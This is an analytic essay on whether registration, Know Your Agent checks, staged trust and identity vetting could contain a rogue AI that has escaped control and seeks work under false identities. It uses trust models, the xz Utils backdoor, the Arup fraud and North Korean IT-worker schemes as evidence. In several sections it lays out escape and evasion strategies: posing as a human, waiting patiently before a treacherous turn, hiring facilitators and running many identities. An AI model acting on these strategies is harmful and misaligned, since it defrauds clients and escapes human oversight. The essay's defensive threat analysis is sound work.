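*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* draws on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The paper suggests registering certain AIs as legal persons so that courts could act against the AI itself in a similar way. An AI would need a certificate to do business, and the authorities could revoke it. Unlike an A-corp, an AI might qualify without a human owner if it had enough money to pay for damage. A registrar could demand a deposit, which the AI would forfeit for breaking the rules.

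The comparison with ships also shows a difficulty, because a ship is valuable in itself and has to dock somewhere, whereas an AI's certificate is worth something only if other parties refuse to deal with AIs that lack one.

The paper borrows from medieval outlawry, in which a court could declare someone an outlaw and anyone could then punish him without breaking the law. An AI that lost its registration would become a "digital outlaw". Other agents would have to refuse it service or risk sanctions themselves, and the rules might let them seize its assets. According to the paper, this would force the outlaw “either into irrelevance or the informal economy”.

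If the barrier made the AI irrelevant, it would have worked. If the AI ended up in the informal economy instead, it might earn less and pay more for servers, but many human criminals make a living there, and the paper doesn't estimate how well an AI would do. If it earned much more than it cost to run, it could carry on for a long time.

Under the plan, companies that provide base models, the large general-purpose models that many agents depend on, would also check an agent's registration before serving it. Training such a model is expensive, so there are few providers and the authorities can identify them. The check could be a serious obstacle for an agent that relies on a provider's model. But a rogue AI that has taken its own weights doesn't need a provider's permission and only has to find computers to run on. The paper also assumes that providers are already under effective control,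 which leaves out the case where the rogue AI escaped from one of them.

### Know Your Agent

Gong proposes a set of checks called Know Your Agent, which adapts KYC to software that can spend money on someone's behalf. A firm would establish:

- who operates the agent, and which legal person ultimately stands behind it
- what the agent can do, and which model and tools it uses
- what it has permission to do, including how much it can spend
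- what evidence links each action to an instruction
- who can stop the agent, dispute what it did or put things right

The firm would keep checking, because an agent can change its model or tools after approval. Gong stresses that capability is different from authority. An agent may be able to place a trade without having permission to do so.

A rogue AI could answer honestly about its capabilities and make a good impression, but it would have to lie about who is responsible for it and who can fix any problems, and keep those lies consistent across checks. Gong also thinks that a new counterparty or an unusual payment should trigger human review, while small routine payments can go through automatically. A rogue AI looking for work is a new counterparty to every firm it approaches, which somewhat supports the idea that an expanding AI would face more scrutiny than one that kept the same few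 clients.

Existing registries offer less assurance. Developers working with the Ethereum blockchain have built public registries where AI agents can list their services and collect feedback. Gong cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them, and another study that found many registrations but little real use. Gong also lists fake feedback and cheap new identities among the risks. A client learns little from a registry entry unless someone has verified it.

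These checks also do not apply everywhere. Gong explains that a software agent cannot simply appear as a counterparty in regulated finance, because somebody has to open an account, pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks and accept liability. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain carry out the trades, software can already transact without these steps.

### AIs that never register

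Registration binds only those who register. A rogue AI can claim to be a human programmer, and then nobody will ask for its certificate.

*How to Count AIs* concedes much of this objection. An AI may present false credentials or falsely claim to belong to an A-corp. The paper says “market demand for verification accomplishes little” unless someone can detect such lies and the law punishes them. Some clients, such as people buying illegal goods, want anonymity themselves. Others prefer not to check, because checks cost money and a client who never asked can say it didn't know. Voluntary checks also do nothing for people who never chose to deal with the AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car.

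The paper therefore proposes legally requiring AIs to take significant economic actions only through a registered A-corp, and requiring businesses to verify the credentials of any AI agent they deal with. A business that failed to verify them might share liability for any resulting harm. Anyone presenting false credentials would face civil and criminal penalties.

This partly meets the objection, because it gives the duty to a party that courts can punish, whatever the rogue AI's own attitude to the law. Suppose a server company makes $40 from each new customer and a check costs $5. One customer in 10,000 is a rogue AI that does $1 million of damage to other people, an average of $100 per customer. If the company isn't liable, it saves $5 by not checking. If it is liable for whatever its unchecked customers do, it loses an average of $60 on each of them, so it will check.

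However, a company that can avoid liability by checking credentials has a reason to pick the cheapest check the law accepts. If that check misses most false credentials, it will protect the company from lawsuits without making the public much safer from rogue AIs.

The paper says that its rules would put no new identification burden on humans acting for themselves. A client would therefore have to ask for credentials only if it knew or suspected that it was dealing with an AI, which gives a rogue AI a strong reason to pose as a human. This gap is smaller in trades such as banking, where human customers already face checks. To close it elsewhere, lawmakers would have to require checks on everyone who sells remote work or rents a server, which would put a new burden on humans after all.

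A rogue AI might also look for business in countries that impose no such duty. *How to Count AIs* suggests that large economies could act first and put pressure on other countries by controlling access to their markets and computing power. It acknowledges that international agreement would be slow.

### What checks cost honest newcomers

Checking everyone burdens honest people, especially newcomers. In the example above, the server company spends $50,000 to check 10,000 customers, one of whom is a rogue AI that would do $1 million of damage. The check is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of catching the AI. But if it also wrongly turns away 1% of honest applicants, that is a hundred people, who might have an expired passport, no fixed address or a name that doesn't match their bank account. Losing them costs the company only $4,000. Some of them may lose their living, and neither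 the company nor the law's designers would see that harm in the accounts.

Even accurate records can hurt newcomers. Hadfield and Koh point to research in which good records lead clients to choose the same few agents with long, favourable histories, which is inefficient. They ask whether an AI that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist permanently. Erasing old records can give newcomers and reformed agents a better chance, but it also lets a dishonest AI start again.

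A small business launching its first AI agent could have a similar difficulty. One version of the scheme in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* would require an established organisation to supervise a new agent, and might also require other agents to accept it. The organisation and those agents could share the penalty if the new agent later misbehaved. This would make it harder for a deregistered AI to return under another name, but would also give established firms a good excuse to keep out a competitor.

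*How to Count AIs* suggests some ways to lighten the burden. An A-corp's credential could work like a credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid but the issuer keeps the holder's details private unless a legal order requires their release. Lawmakers could also limit the duties to high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, which would spare most newcomers. But a rogue AI that needs $3,000 a month for servers might earn it by fixing small websites or writing product descriptions, and the duties wouldn't apply to that work.

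A refundable deposit would distinguish honest newcomers from repeat offenders better than a fee. With a $10,000 deposit and a 5% interest rate, an honest newcomer gives up $500 a year in interest and gets the deposit back on leaving, while an AI that keeps losing its registration forfeits $10,000 each time. But a well-funded rogue AI could afford to forfeit the deposit more than once, and a newcomer with no savings couldn't pay it. An insurer might put up the money for the newcomer, and would then have its own reason to find out who the newcomer was.

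## How much a single betrayal of trust can gain

A newcomer who can't afford a deposit can still offer a client a trial. The client assigns a small job, checks the result, and offers a bigger one if the first went well. Even if a rogue AI needs trust only once, its betrayal can take only what the client has entrusted to it by then. In its first week, that might be a $500 advance. To get more, the AI usually has to do honest work first, without its false identity being discovered.

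The gain from a single betrayal therefore depends largely on how quickly clients entrust more to a worker and how often they detect a false identity along the way.

### Friends, enemies and small loans

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who has to decide whether to trust another person without knowing whether that person is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with different ones. Promises don't help, because an enemy can make the same promises as a friend. The only way to become credible is to keep providing accurate information or useful services, so an enemy has a reason to provide them too. He acts as a friend while little is at stake, and deceives once that would gain him more than his reputation is worth.

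In one of Sobel's models, a lender chooses how much to lend to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy. The loans grow gradually. An enemy who expects his good name to be worth $20,000 in later dealings will repay a $5,000 loan but keep a $50,000 one. This behavior is much like the treacherous turn, except that the lender decides how much the borrower can steal.

### How fast a client can raise the stakes

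Hua and Watson (2022) study the same problem in *Starting small in project choice*, using a manager and a new worker. In each period, the manager chooses a level of responsibility $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the worker cooperates, both sides gain $\alpha$ and the relationship continues. If he betrays the manager, he gains $\alpha x$, the manager loses $\alpha c$, and the relationship ends. The manager doesn't know $x$, which measures how tempting betrayal is for this worker.

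If $\delta$ is the weight on the next period, a lifetime of honest work at full responsibility is worth $1/(1-\delta)$. A worker whose gain from betrayal, $x$, is higher than this will betray the manager sooner or later. In Hua and Watson's illustrations, $\delta$ is about 0.905, which puts the threshold at about 10.5 periods of honest work.

The manager would like them to give themselves away while their responsibilities are small. But a worker who expects a promotion has a reason to wait for it. He can betray the manager now and gain $\alpha x$, or cooperate for one more period and betray her at the next level, $\alpha'$. Waiting is better if

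$$\alpha + \delta\alpha' x > \alpha x, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{\alpha'}{\alpha} > \frac{1-1/x}{\delta}.$$

For a worker with $x=30$, the right-hand side is about 1.07, so he will wait if his responsibilities grow by more than 7% per period. This threshold never exceeds $1/\delta$, or growth of about 10.5%, however large $x$ is. If $\delta$ is 0.99, that maximum is about 1%. Real clients promote people much faster than that. A patient AI would therefore have reason to wait under almost any schedule a client is likely to use, unless it expected someone to expose it first.

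Sticking to a slow schedule is also hard. In Joel Watson's earlier paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, partners set the stakes together, and in the best arrangements the bad partners reveal themselves quickly. Hua and Watson explain why a manager who is free to change her mind may not get this result. Suppose all the bad workers were expected to betray her in the first period. Anyone who cooperated then would look trustworthy, and she would be tempted to skip 28 periods of gradual increases and grant full responsibility at once. A bad worker who foresaw this would behave well for one period. In the equilibria that survive such temptations, responsibility rises just fast enough to make the most tempted remaining worker indifferent between betraying her now and waiting one more period.

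Starting small still helps the client a great deal. Suppose an honest contractor would be worth $100,000 to a client and a dishonest one would cost it $1 million. If the client had to grant full access immediately, it should hire only someone it was at least 91% sure of. Hua and Watson find that a client who can start small always has some level of trust worth offering, however rare good workers are. When the client can adjust access almost continuously, their equations imply a starting level of

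$$\alpha_0 = q^{\,1+rc},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the worker is good, $r$ is the rate at which both sides discount the future, and $c$ is the loss from betrayal at full access, measured in periods of honest gain. If $r$ is 1% a month and a betrayal would cost the client 100 months of gain, the exponent is 2. A client who is 90% sure of a worker would then start at 81% of full access, and a client who is only 10% sure would start at 1%. A rogue AI with a thin, invented history would probably be treated more like the second worker, at least by a client who noticed how thin the history was.

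*Starting Small*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, provides some experimental support for starting with small stakes. People played two rounds of a game in which each player could cooperate with the other or betray them. Players who could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds learned to put less at risk in the first, and they gained more from doing so than players who had the same division imposed on them. The method relies on later stakes being larger, but not too much larger. Two rounds are too few to test it against someone prepared to wait for years.

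### When a name costs nothing to replace

So far we have assumed that a betrayal ends the relationship and that the worker has nowhere else to go. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask what happens if someone can come back under another name. They cite a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and expelled her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another.

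In the model, many players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, the betrayer gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If neither cooperates, both get nothing. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. This stops working when players can change names freely, because a player can betray someone, gain the extra point and return as a newcomer. The remedy is for established players to take advantage of newcomers for a while, which makes starting over unpleasant. Newcomers put up with it because a good record is worth having. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues".

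The dues are a cost to honest newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. If a fraction $m$ of the players leaves each period and new players replace them, the average gain per period falls from 1 to

$$1-\frac{m}{2-m},$$

which is about 0.95 when $m$ is 10%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Dues can take many forms in practice. A new seller on the auction site eBay might have to accept lower prices, and among people trading cards for the game Magic, the newcomer had to post his cards first. A remote worker pays dues by accepting low wages and small jobs.

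An AI can change its name more easily than a person can, so clients have even more reason to demand dues, such as a few months of low pay, from a new worker who might be one. But dues only discourage someone who expects to come back and pay them again. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, so nobody in their model can plan a final betrayal. They acknowledge in a footnote that players who choose when to leave create a separate problem. The stakes in their model also stay the same, so dues only have to outweigh the gain from one ordinary betrayal. A worker with access to $1 million has much more to gain, and a few months of low pay under a new name would hardly offset it.

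Friedman and Resnick would prefer to give people names they can't replace. A trusted intermediary would issue each person one pseudonym per community, without learning which pseudonym the person received. This would preserve privacy and stop people from shedding a bad record. A rogue AI would need a human's true identity to apply for a pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let someone else use their identity, but they had no data on this.

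### What one false identity can expect to gain

These models leave out the chance that a client discovers a false identity while the worker is still behaving well. An illustrative calculation shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose a client trusts a new contractor with at most $500 and doubles the limit after each stage that goes well. After 11 doublings the limit is $1,024,000, so a contractor who wants to steal about $1 million has to get through 11 stages first. If the chance of discovery at each stage is $d$, a false identity survives all 11 stages with probability $(1-d)^{11}$.

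| Chance of discovery at each stage | Chance of reaching $1 million | Average gain from waiting to steal it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | $321,000 |
| 30% | 2% | $20,000 |
| 50% | 0.05% | $500 |

A 30% chance of discovery at each stage stops 98 of every 100 identities. But an AI that cares only about its average gain should still wait rather than steal $500 immediately. Ignoring wages, waiting through a stage increases the average gain if the growth factor of the stakes, multiplied by the chance of avoiding discovery, is more than 1. If the stakes double at each stage, this is true for any chance of discovery below 50%.

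A slower schedule changes when the AI should steal, as well as its odds of going undiscovered. If the client raised the limit by only 10% per stage and had a 10% chance of discovering the AI each time, each stage would multiply the AI's expected gain by $1.1\times0.9=0.99$, so it would do slightly better to steal at the start. But reaching $1 million would take 80 stages, or nearly seven years at one stage a month, and the client would have to keep a good programmer on small jobs for much of that time.

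Averages can also be misleading. An AI with one identity and no savings might not want to gamble its income on a 2% chance, but one that could run many identities at once would care more about the average.

The 31% figure assumes that each stage is a new test. If the client looks at a passport at the start and never checks again, an identity that passes the first time will probably keep passing, and the AI's chances are much better than 31%. Repeating the same check at all eleven stages might catch little more than doing it once. The AI's chances are worse if the client adds different checks as the stakes rise, such as calling a former employer and later asking to meet in person.

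The client loses most of this protection if it grants high access on day one. If the only check catches 10% of false identities, the AI has a 90% chance of reaching the $1 million immediately. Starting at $64,000 instead of $500 leaves only four doublings. If the chance of discovery at each doubling is 10%, a false identity goes undiscovered through all four 66% of the time, and if it is 30%, 24%.

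The software company in the earlier example let its contractor change the payment code within a week. It could have had her work for a few months on a copy of the system with invented customers, while a colleague reviewed her changes and decided when to release them. But she would have been less useful, and the colleague's time would have cost money.

A theft of $1 million would cover nearly 28 years of server bills for the AI that spends $3,000 a month on them. If the AI could keep and spend the money, it would have little need for future business, as premise 2 assumes, but the authorities could still find its servers and switch them off.

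### The xz Utils backdoor

Someone has already nearly succeeded at a long deception of this kind. xz Utils is free file-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system, and for years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first, harmless improvement in October 2021, followed by others that seem harmless even in retrospect. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a new version. The Intercept (2024) describes Jia Tan as a co-maintainer who could add code without anyone's approval.

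In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to take control of other people's computers. About five weeks later, a developer named Andres Freund found it. He alerted Linux distributors privately on 28 March and warned the public the next day. TechTarget quotes Freund as saying that Linux distributions had not yet widely adopted the affected versions, and that those that had were mostly using them in pre-release editions. So the attacker seems to have gained little from more than two years of work, though a few more months might have given them access to a great many servers.

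Jia Tan went undetected at every stage of gaining trust. The work was good, and reviewing it more carefully in 2022 would probably have revealed nothing. Duo quotes Feross Aboukhadijeh, head of the software company Socket, who points out that the attacker was legitimately authorised to publish the software. Checking for tampering after publication would therefore not have helped.

But Collin's position differed from that of a client with $1 million at risk. He described xz Utils as an unpaid hobby project and said he had limited time for it. Other correspondents, whom *Timeline of the xz open source attack* considers likely to be fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed him to hand over control. Nobody was paying him to check identities, and most of the damage would have fallen on people who ran Linux servers and may never have heard of him. Jia Tan's access to xz Utils also didn't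 rise in small steps. For the first year or so, Collin had to accept each change Jia Tan proposed, and then Jia Tan could make changes alone.

Waiting was also risky for the attacker. Less than a week after the backdoor was added, another developer proposed a change elsewhere in Linux that would apparently have defeated the attack. Kevin Beaumont, who wrote about the case, speculates that the attacker hurried because they knew this change was coming. The models of staged trust assume that a larger gain will still be available later, which isn't always true of software.

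A rogue AI would have had to pay for its computers during this unpaid work. At $3,000 a month, 28 months would cost $84,000, so the AI would need other income or stolen computing power. A human attacker with a salary or government backing could wait more cheaply.

It is hard to say how often such a plan would succeed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes this as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Perhaps few people have the patience, or others have done it without anyone noticing. The case is good evidence that one invented person can earn a powerful position through work alone, but we can't estimate from a single case whether the chance of discovery at each stage is closer to 1% or 30%.

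### The Arup fraud

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25 million in early 2024 to fraudsters who had no track record with it. An employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with senior colleagues whom the fraudsters had faked, and made the payments they asked for. The deception took days, and came to light when the employee checked with head office.

Under the doubling schedule, a new contractor would have to complete 16 stages before a client trusted him with $25 million. The fraudsters skipped all of them by impersonating people the employee already had reason to obey. They also had to keep up the pretence only briefly, which is easier than holding down a job under a false name.

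Arup wasn't hiring anyone, so the case is weak evidence about whether a rogue AI could find work. But it weakens the idea that a large theft requires a long period of good behaviour. The $25 million would pay for nearly 700 copies of the example AI for a year, at $3,000 a month each. An AI that could steal this much by impersonating an executive would have little reason to spend 28 months fixing software without pay. Promoting new contractors slowly doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because the person who moves the money is an honest employee who already has access. It would help more to require a second person to confirm large payments, using a phone number the company already had.

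### Which jobs put a large stake within one worker's reach

A lot of remote work offers little to steal. A client who orders a $300 translation of a public brochure and pays on delivery risks some lost time and perhaps a missed deadline. The same is true of most product descriptions, illustrations and transcripts, as long as the material isn't confidential. The AI could do this work honestly for ten years without any client having more than a few hundred dollars at risk.

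A rogue AI could use its good reputation to defraud many clients at once. If a hundred clients each paid $200 in advance, it could take the $20,000 and disappear. A marketplace that holds each payment until the client accepts the work removes most of that opportunity. The AI could then either earn ordinary wages or steal amounts that would barely cover its server bill.

Programming is harder to classify, because the danger depends more on the worker's permissions than on the job title or the fee. Someone who repairs a small shop's website for $500 may be able to read every customer's details, while a much better-paid programmer at a bank may be unable to release a single line without two colleagues' approval. The shop can limit the loss by giving the worker a copy of the site without customer data, but it may not know how. Requiring two approvals helps only if they come from different people.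 In the xz Utils case, several names that probably belonged to the same attacker worked toward the same goal.

One worker can have access to a decisive stake in jobs where they can act alone and others bear the consequences. Examples include publishing updates to widely used software, administering a company's servers, approving large payments, and holding the keys to a digital currency fund. The possible loss in these jobs is unrelated to the worker's pay, and it may fall on someone other than the client. Confidential data is a further difficulty because canceling a password doesn't recover data that someone has already copied.

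Careful clients divide most of these powers among several people. This is hardest for small organisations, where one person does everything, and in emergencies, such as when a company with a broken payment system must give an outsider full access that night.

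## Whether an AI can pass as an accountable worker

To reach any of these positions, a rogue AI would have to convince someone that it was a particular person, with a name, an address and a past. North Korea has tried something similar for years with human programmers. UN sanctions require member states to send home almost all North Koreans who earn money in their territory, and in many countries a company that hires one may be breaking the law. The North Korean government still has thousands of people doing remote IT work for foreign companies under stolen or invented names, and it takes a large share of their pay.

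These workers are about as unaccountable to their employers as a rogue AI would be. An employer that discovers the deception usually has nobody to sue. Western police can't easily arrest someone in China or North Korea, and a bad reference only damages a name the worker can drop. These workers still get jobs, so the accountability barrier doesn't keep out everyone beyond the reach of a court.

### How many jobs they get

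Estimates of the scheme's income in 2024 vary widely. The US Treasury put it at nearly $800 million in a March 2026 press release, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of countries that tracks breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, estimated $350 million to $800 million, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024*.

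Another common figure, about $500 million a year, comes from a 2024 report on more than 100,000 North Koreans working abroad in all trades, including sewing and construction. *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), a study of North Korean IT workers' internal documents by the security research teams Flare and IBM X-Force, cites this figure. Readers of Help Net Security's summary of the study, *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks*, could easily mistake it for the income from IT work alone.

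Flare and IBM X-Force also cite a UN estimate of 3,000 to 10,000 workers in 2023, which seems to cover only the IT workers. Combined with the monitoring team's range, this would mean each worker brings in between $35,000 and $267,000 a year. The AI in the earlier examples spends $36,000 a year on servers, so it would lose money at the low end and could pay to run six more copies of itself at the high end.

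Counts from individual operations give a better idea of how often employers accept these applicants. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, an August 2026 report by the security company Recorded Future, describes several groups of workers, probably in China, who shared at least 22 invented identities. They sometimes sent 60 or more applications a day. One group applied to over 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. Recorded Future thinks it highly likely that the workers held jobs at ten or more organisations.

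Nisos, a company that investigates this kind of fraud, studied a team of up to 22 workers who sent at least 166,893 applications in about nine months and received at least 76 job offers. TechRadar reports that the team had more than 21,000 interviews. The team averaged about 2,200 applications and 276 interviews per offer.

This success rate is very low, but it's only weak evidence that screening works. Employers turn down most honest applicants too, and nobody knows how many of these workers were rejected out of suspicion. The workers also don't need a high success rate, since seventy-six offers are more than three for each of them. A company that turned one away did nothing to protect the next company. Alexander Leslie, an adviser at Recorded Future, points out in ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’* that a company sees only the application it receives. Screening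 means that getting each job takes more applications, but an applicant who can send thousands will still find work somewhere.

Stricter vetting does seem to help. In July 2026 an FBI official, Todd Hemmen, told a conference that the bureau had just found a North Korean working remotely for the US government. Experts interviewed by Federal News Network for *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) thought the worker was very probably a contractor, because applicants for permanent federal jobs go through extensive background investigations. Support staff at contractors often don't. In an earlier case, a Maryland man obtained software work for the Federal Aviation Administration in his own name and let a North Korean in China do it.

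### How long the jobs last

According to Help Net Security's summary of the Flare and IBM X-Force study, most of the jobs end within weeks or months, often because the work is poor or the worker is hard to reach. Recorded Future watched one manager praise a worker's code and then complain that he had missed a meeting at short notice. The workers used several identities at once, at least four in one case, and put interviews for new jobs ahead of meetings at the ones they had.

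Short jobs bring in modest sums. US prosecutors allege that a group they indicted in Ohio earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025, or roughly $43,000 per company. For a worker who planned to wait years and then steal a large amount, being fired for missing meetings would be as bad as being exposed.

But even a short job can give a worker time to do harm if the client grants broad access early. The Justice Department's April 2026 press release *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a worker who had access to a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The worker stole technical data subject to US export controls in less than eleven weeks.

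Flare and IBM X-Force conclude that wages are the overriding motive for most of these workers, which fits the idea that an unaccountable worker behaves reasonably well while the job is worth keeping. So does their behaviour after dismissal, when they have no wages left to lose and no court can reach them. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) covers FBI warnings that some workers threatened to leak company data unless their former employers paid them, and that some made death threats against former managers. However, the FBI also says that the workers almost always take data out of the company, even while employed, because most of them have to record their screens so that their own managers can track their work.

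All of these figures come from discovered cases. Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026 and thinks there are many more. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, so it has some interest in the problem looking large, but it is hard to see how anyone could count undetected workers.

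### What the FBI tells employers

On 13 October 2026 the FBI published *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*, a notice to companies and the public. Its main advice to employers is that no single indicator reliably identifies these workers. Much of what they do looks like ordinary remote work. For example, they connect to their computers remotely, as many honest employees do.

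The FBI does list some patterns. The workers change bank accounts, addresses and social media accounts unusually often, because providers keep banning them. They also install software unrelated to their job. The FBI thinks employers can make things harder for them by asking for several forms of identification or checking an applicant's documents live, but it doesn't claim that this will keep them out. It also warns against relying on lists of banned names, since many of the names belong to identity theft victims who may want jobs themselves.

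The bureau instead recommends "identity in depth", an idea from cybersecurity, where a company assumes that an intruder will get past some of its defences and adds others behind them. In hiring, this means that the employer keeps verifying who the worker is after the job starts, limits what the worker can access, and has its recruiters, managers and security staff share what they notice. For example, a recruiter may have noticed an odd change of address and a manager may have noticed that the worker never seems to remember last week's meeting, but neither observation alone would justify an investigation.

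Employers who wait for several weak warning signs before rejecting an applicant turn away far fewer honest people, but they also miss more impostors. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants are using false identities, and a certain warning sign appears in 80% of them and in 5% of honest applicants. An employer who rejects everyone with that sign turns away 80 impostors and 4,995 honest people. If there are three such signs, each independent of the others, and the employer rejects only applicants who show all three, it turns away about 51 of the 100 impostors and 12 honest people.

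In practice, warning signs aren't independent. A programmer who has just moved house might have a new address, a new bank account and an unexpected location, all for the same innocent reason. The FBI therefore suggests that a combination of signs should lead to closer scrutiny rather than automatic rejection. It says aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and filtering out qualified applicants.

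US law also limits how strictly employers can vet workers. Writing on Mondaq, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that screening by accent, surname or perceived national origin can be illegal discrimination. It also tells employers not to demand more documents than the law requires when they check an employee's right to work. This advice is in tension with the FBI's suggestion that employers consider requiring a US passport or several forms of identification. A cautious employer would apply the same checks to everyone in similar jobs, which is fairer but puts most of the burden on honest applicants.

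### Whether facilitators defeat the barrier or restore it

The FBI reports that better detection has pushed the workers towards paid facilitators. Not all facilitators know what they are part of. Many run what investigators call laptop farms, homes where they keep employers' laptops switched on for workers who are abroad. Others attend interviews, lend social media accounts with years of genuine history, or stand in for the worker at checks that require someone to be there in person. CrowdStrike says laptop farms solve physical, financial and legal problems that the workers can't easily overcome from abroad.

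On one view, facilitators show that the barrier doesn't work, because a worker who could never pass a check can hire someone to help. On another, the barrier does work, because the worker still needs a human whom the police can arrest, and that person meets the demand for accountability, if indirectly.

A case the Justice Department described in an April 2026 press release is useful for comparing these views. From about 2021 to October 2024, a group used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, and earned over $5 million for North Korea. Six facilitators in the United States kept the companies' laptops at home and set up shell companies to receive the wages. Two of them, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, received prison sentences of nine years and nearly eight years.

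For the companies, the facilitators were a poor substitute for an accountable worker. The companies didn't know the facilitators existed, so they couldn't have vetted them or threatened to sue them. The names in the companies' records belonged to people who had never heard of the job. The scheme cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, computer repairs and other damage. The judge ordered the two men to forfeit the $600,000 they had received to the government. He also ordered one of them to pay $29,236 in restitution, about 1% of the damage. The companies could in principle sue the men for more, but it is unclear how much they would recover.

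The threat of prison also did little to restrain the people with access to the companies' data. Eight other defendants, indicted in June 2025, were still at large when the judge passed sentence. Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, described the authorities' general approach in a Justice Department announcement that month: “indict overseas IT workers, and arrest their enablers in the United States”. The facilitator who goes to prison is not the worker who steals the data, and may not know what the worker is doing.

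Prosecution might still reduce the supply of facilitators. The six in this case earned nearly $700,000, but two of them received $600,000 of it, so the other four averaged about $25,000 each for up to three years of work. If one of those four regarded eight years in prison as a loss of $400,000, the work would be worth doing only if the chance of such a sentence were below about 6%. Presumably the facilitators thought the chance was lower than that, or didn't think about it. The FBI says that the workers look for people under financial stress, and a person who needs rent money this month may not care much about a risk several years away. Prosecution also doesn't deter a facilitator who believes he is helping an ordinary freelancer.

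Plenty of people seem willing to help. The Justice Department says one broker, a Ukrainian named Didenko, managed as many as 871 proxy identities. Recorded Future found advertisements offering facilitators 10–15% of the worker's earnings, and facilitators in the April case received about 14% of the revenue.

This price lends some support to the argument that the barrier stops only sanctioned deployments, which assumes that evading accountability costs little compared with what the work earns. An AI earning $5,000 a month would pay a facilitator up to $750, leaving it with as little as $1,250 after its server bill instead of $2,000. That could slow its growth by more than a third but wouldn't stop it. The price might rise if prosecutions became more common, or if potential facilitators knew they would be working for a rogue AI.

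So facilitators largely defeat the barrier for the client, but they give the police a person with a home address. In October 2024 investigators searched eight locations in connection with the April case and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, each a possible lead to an employer that had not known it was a victim. In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. That is fewer than five per farm, which fits the bureau's observation that the workers have moved to more, smaller farms so that they lose less in each raid.

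A single suspicious employer can sometimes start this process. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Nisos received an application in June 2025 from a supposed AI specialist in Florida. The interviewers asked how a recent hurricane, which they had made up, had affected him, and he described minor rain and wind. Nisos then pretended to hire him and sent him a laptop it could monitor, which led it to a laptop farm with roughly 40 devices on its network. Few employers have the skills or patience to do this, and most would simply have rejected him.

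### How far the comparison fits an AI

The most obvious difference is that a North Korean programmer has a body. But he isn't in the country where he claims to live, so he needs a facilitator for almost anything physical, just as an AI would. His body helps mainly on video calls, where Recorded Future found that workers were increasingly willing to show their faces. An AI would have to produce a convincing video of a person who doesn't exist, or hire someone to appear for it.

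State support matters more. North Korea picks out mathematically gifted children from middle school onwards and trains them at elite universities. It gives the workers internal systems for tracking jobs and equipment, and it can support a team through months without income. The FBI says no other country puts comparable resources into this kind of fraud. Some of the scheme's $350 million to $800 million is therefore due to government backing, and a single escaped AI that could pay for only a few weeks of servers would be in a much weaker position.

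Personal ties also played a part in at least one case. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. An AI would have no such ties and would have to recruit strangers online. The North Koreans do this too, and Recorded Future's evidence of paid advertisements suggests that they find it worthwhile.

An AI could apply for jobs faster than a person. If each of the 276 interviews per offer in the Nisos case took half an hour, they would take a person 138 hours, or more than three working weeks. Several copies of an AI could do them in parallel within days, for a few hundred dollars in server time. This assumes that the AI is as convincing as the North Koreans. They weren't very convincing, and Recorded Future watched them read out a chatbot's answers word for word, even when the answers were wrong.

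Needing no salary is less of an advantage for an AI than it sounds. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85–90% of the revenue its workers earn, which would leave them little. According to IBTimes UK, the monitoring team thinks only about half reaches the government, so an AI could save more on pay. In either case, an AI has to pay for computers, which may cost more than housing and feeding a programmer.

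The more copies an AI runs, the more it depends on facilitators. Full-time jobs usually require someone to receive a laptop and provide bank and tax details. In the April case, six facilitators served just over 100 companies in about three years, or roughly 17 each. At that rate, an AI that wanted to work for 1,000 companies would need about 60 facilitators. It couldn't copy them as it copies itself, and any of them might talk to the police, keep the wages or let a laptop go offline. Freelance work needs fewer helpers because clients rarely send equipment. But Flare and IBM X-Force note that freelance platforms often demand identity and bank details too, which causes the North Koreans trouble when they run many accounts.

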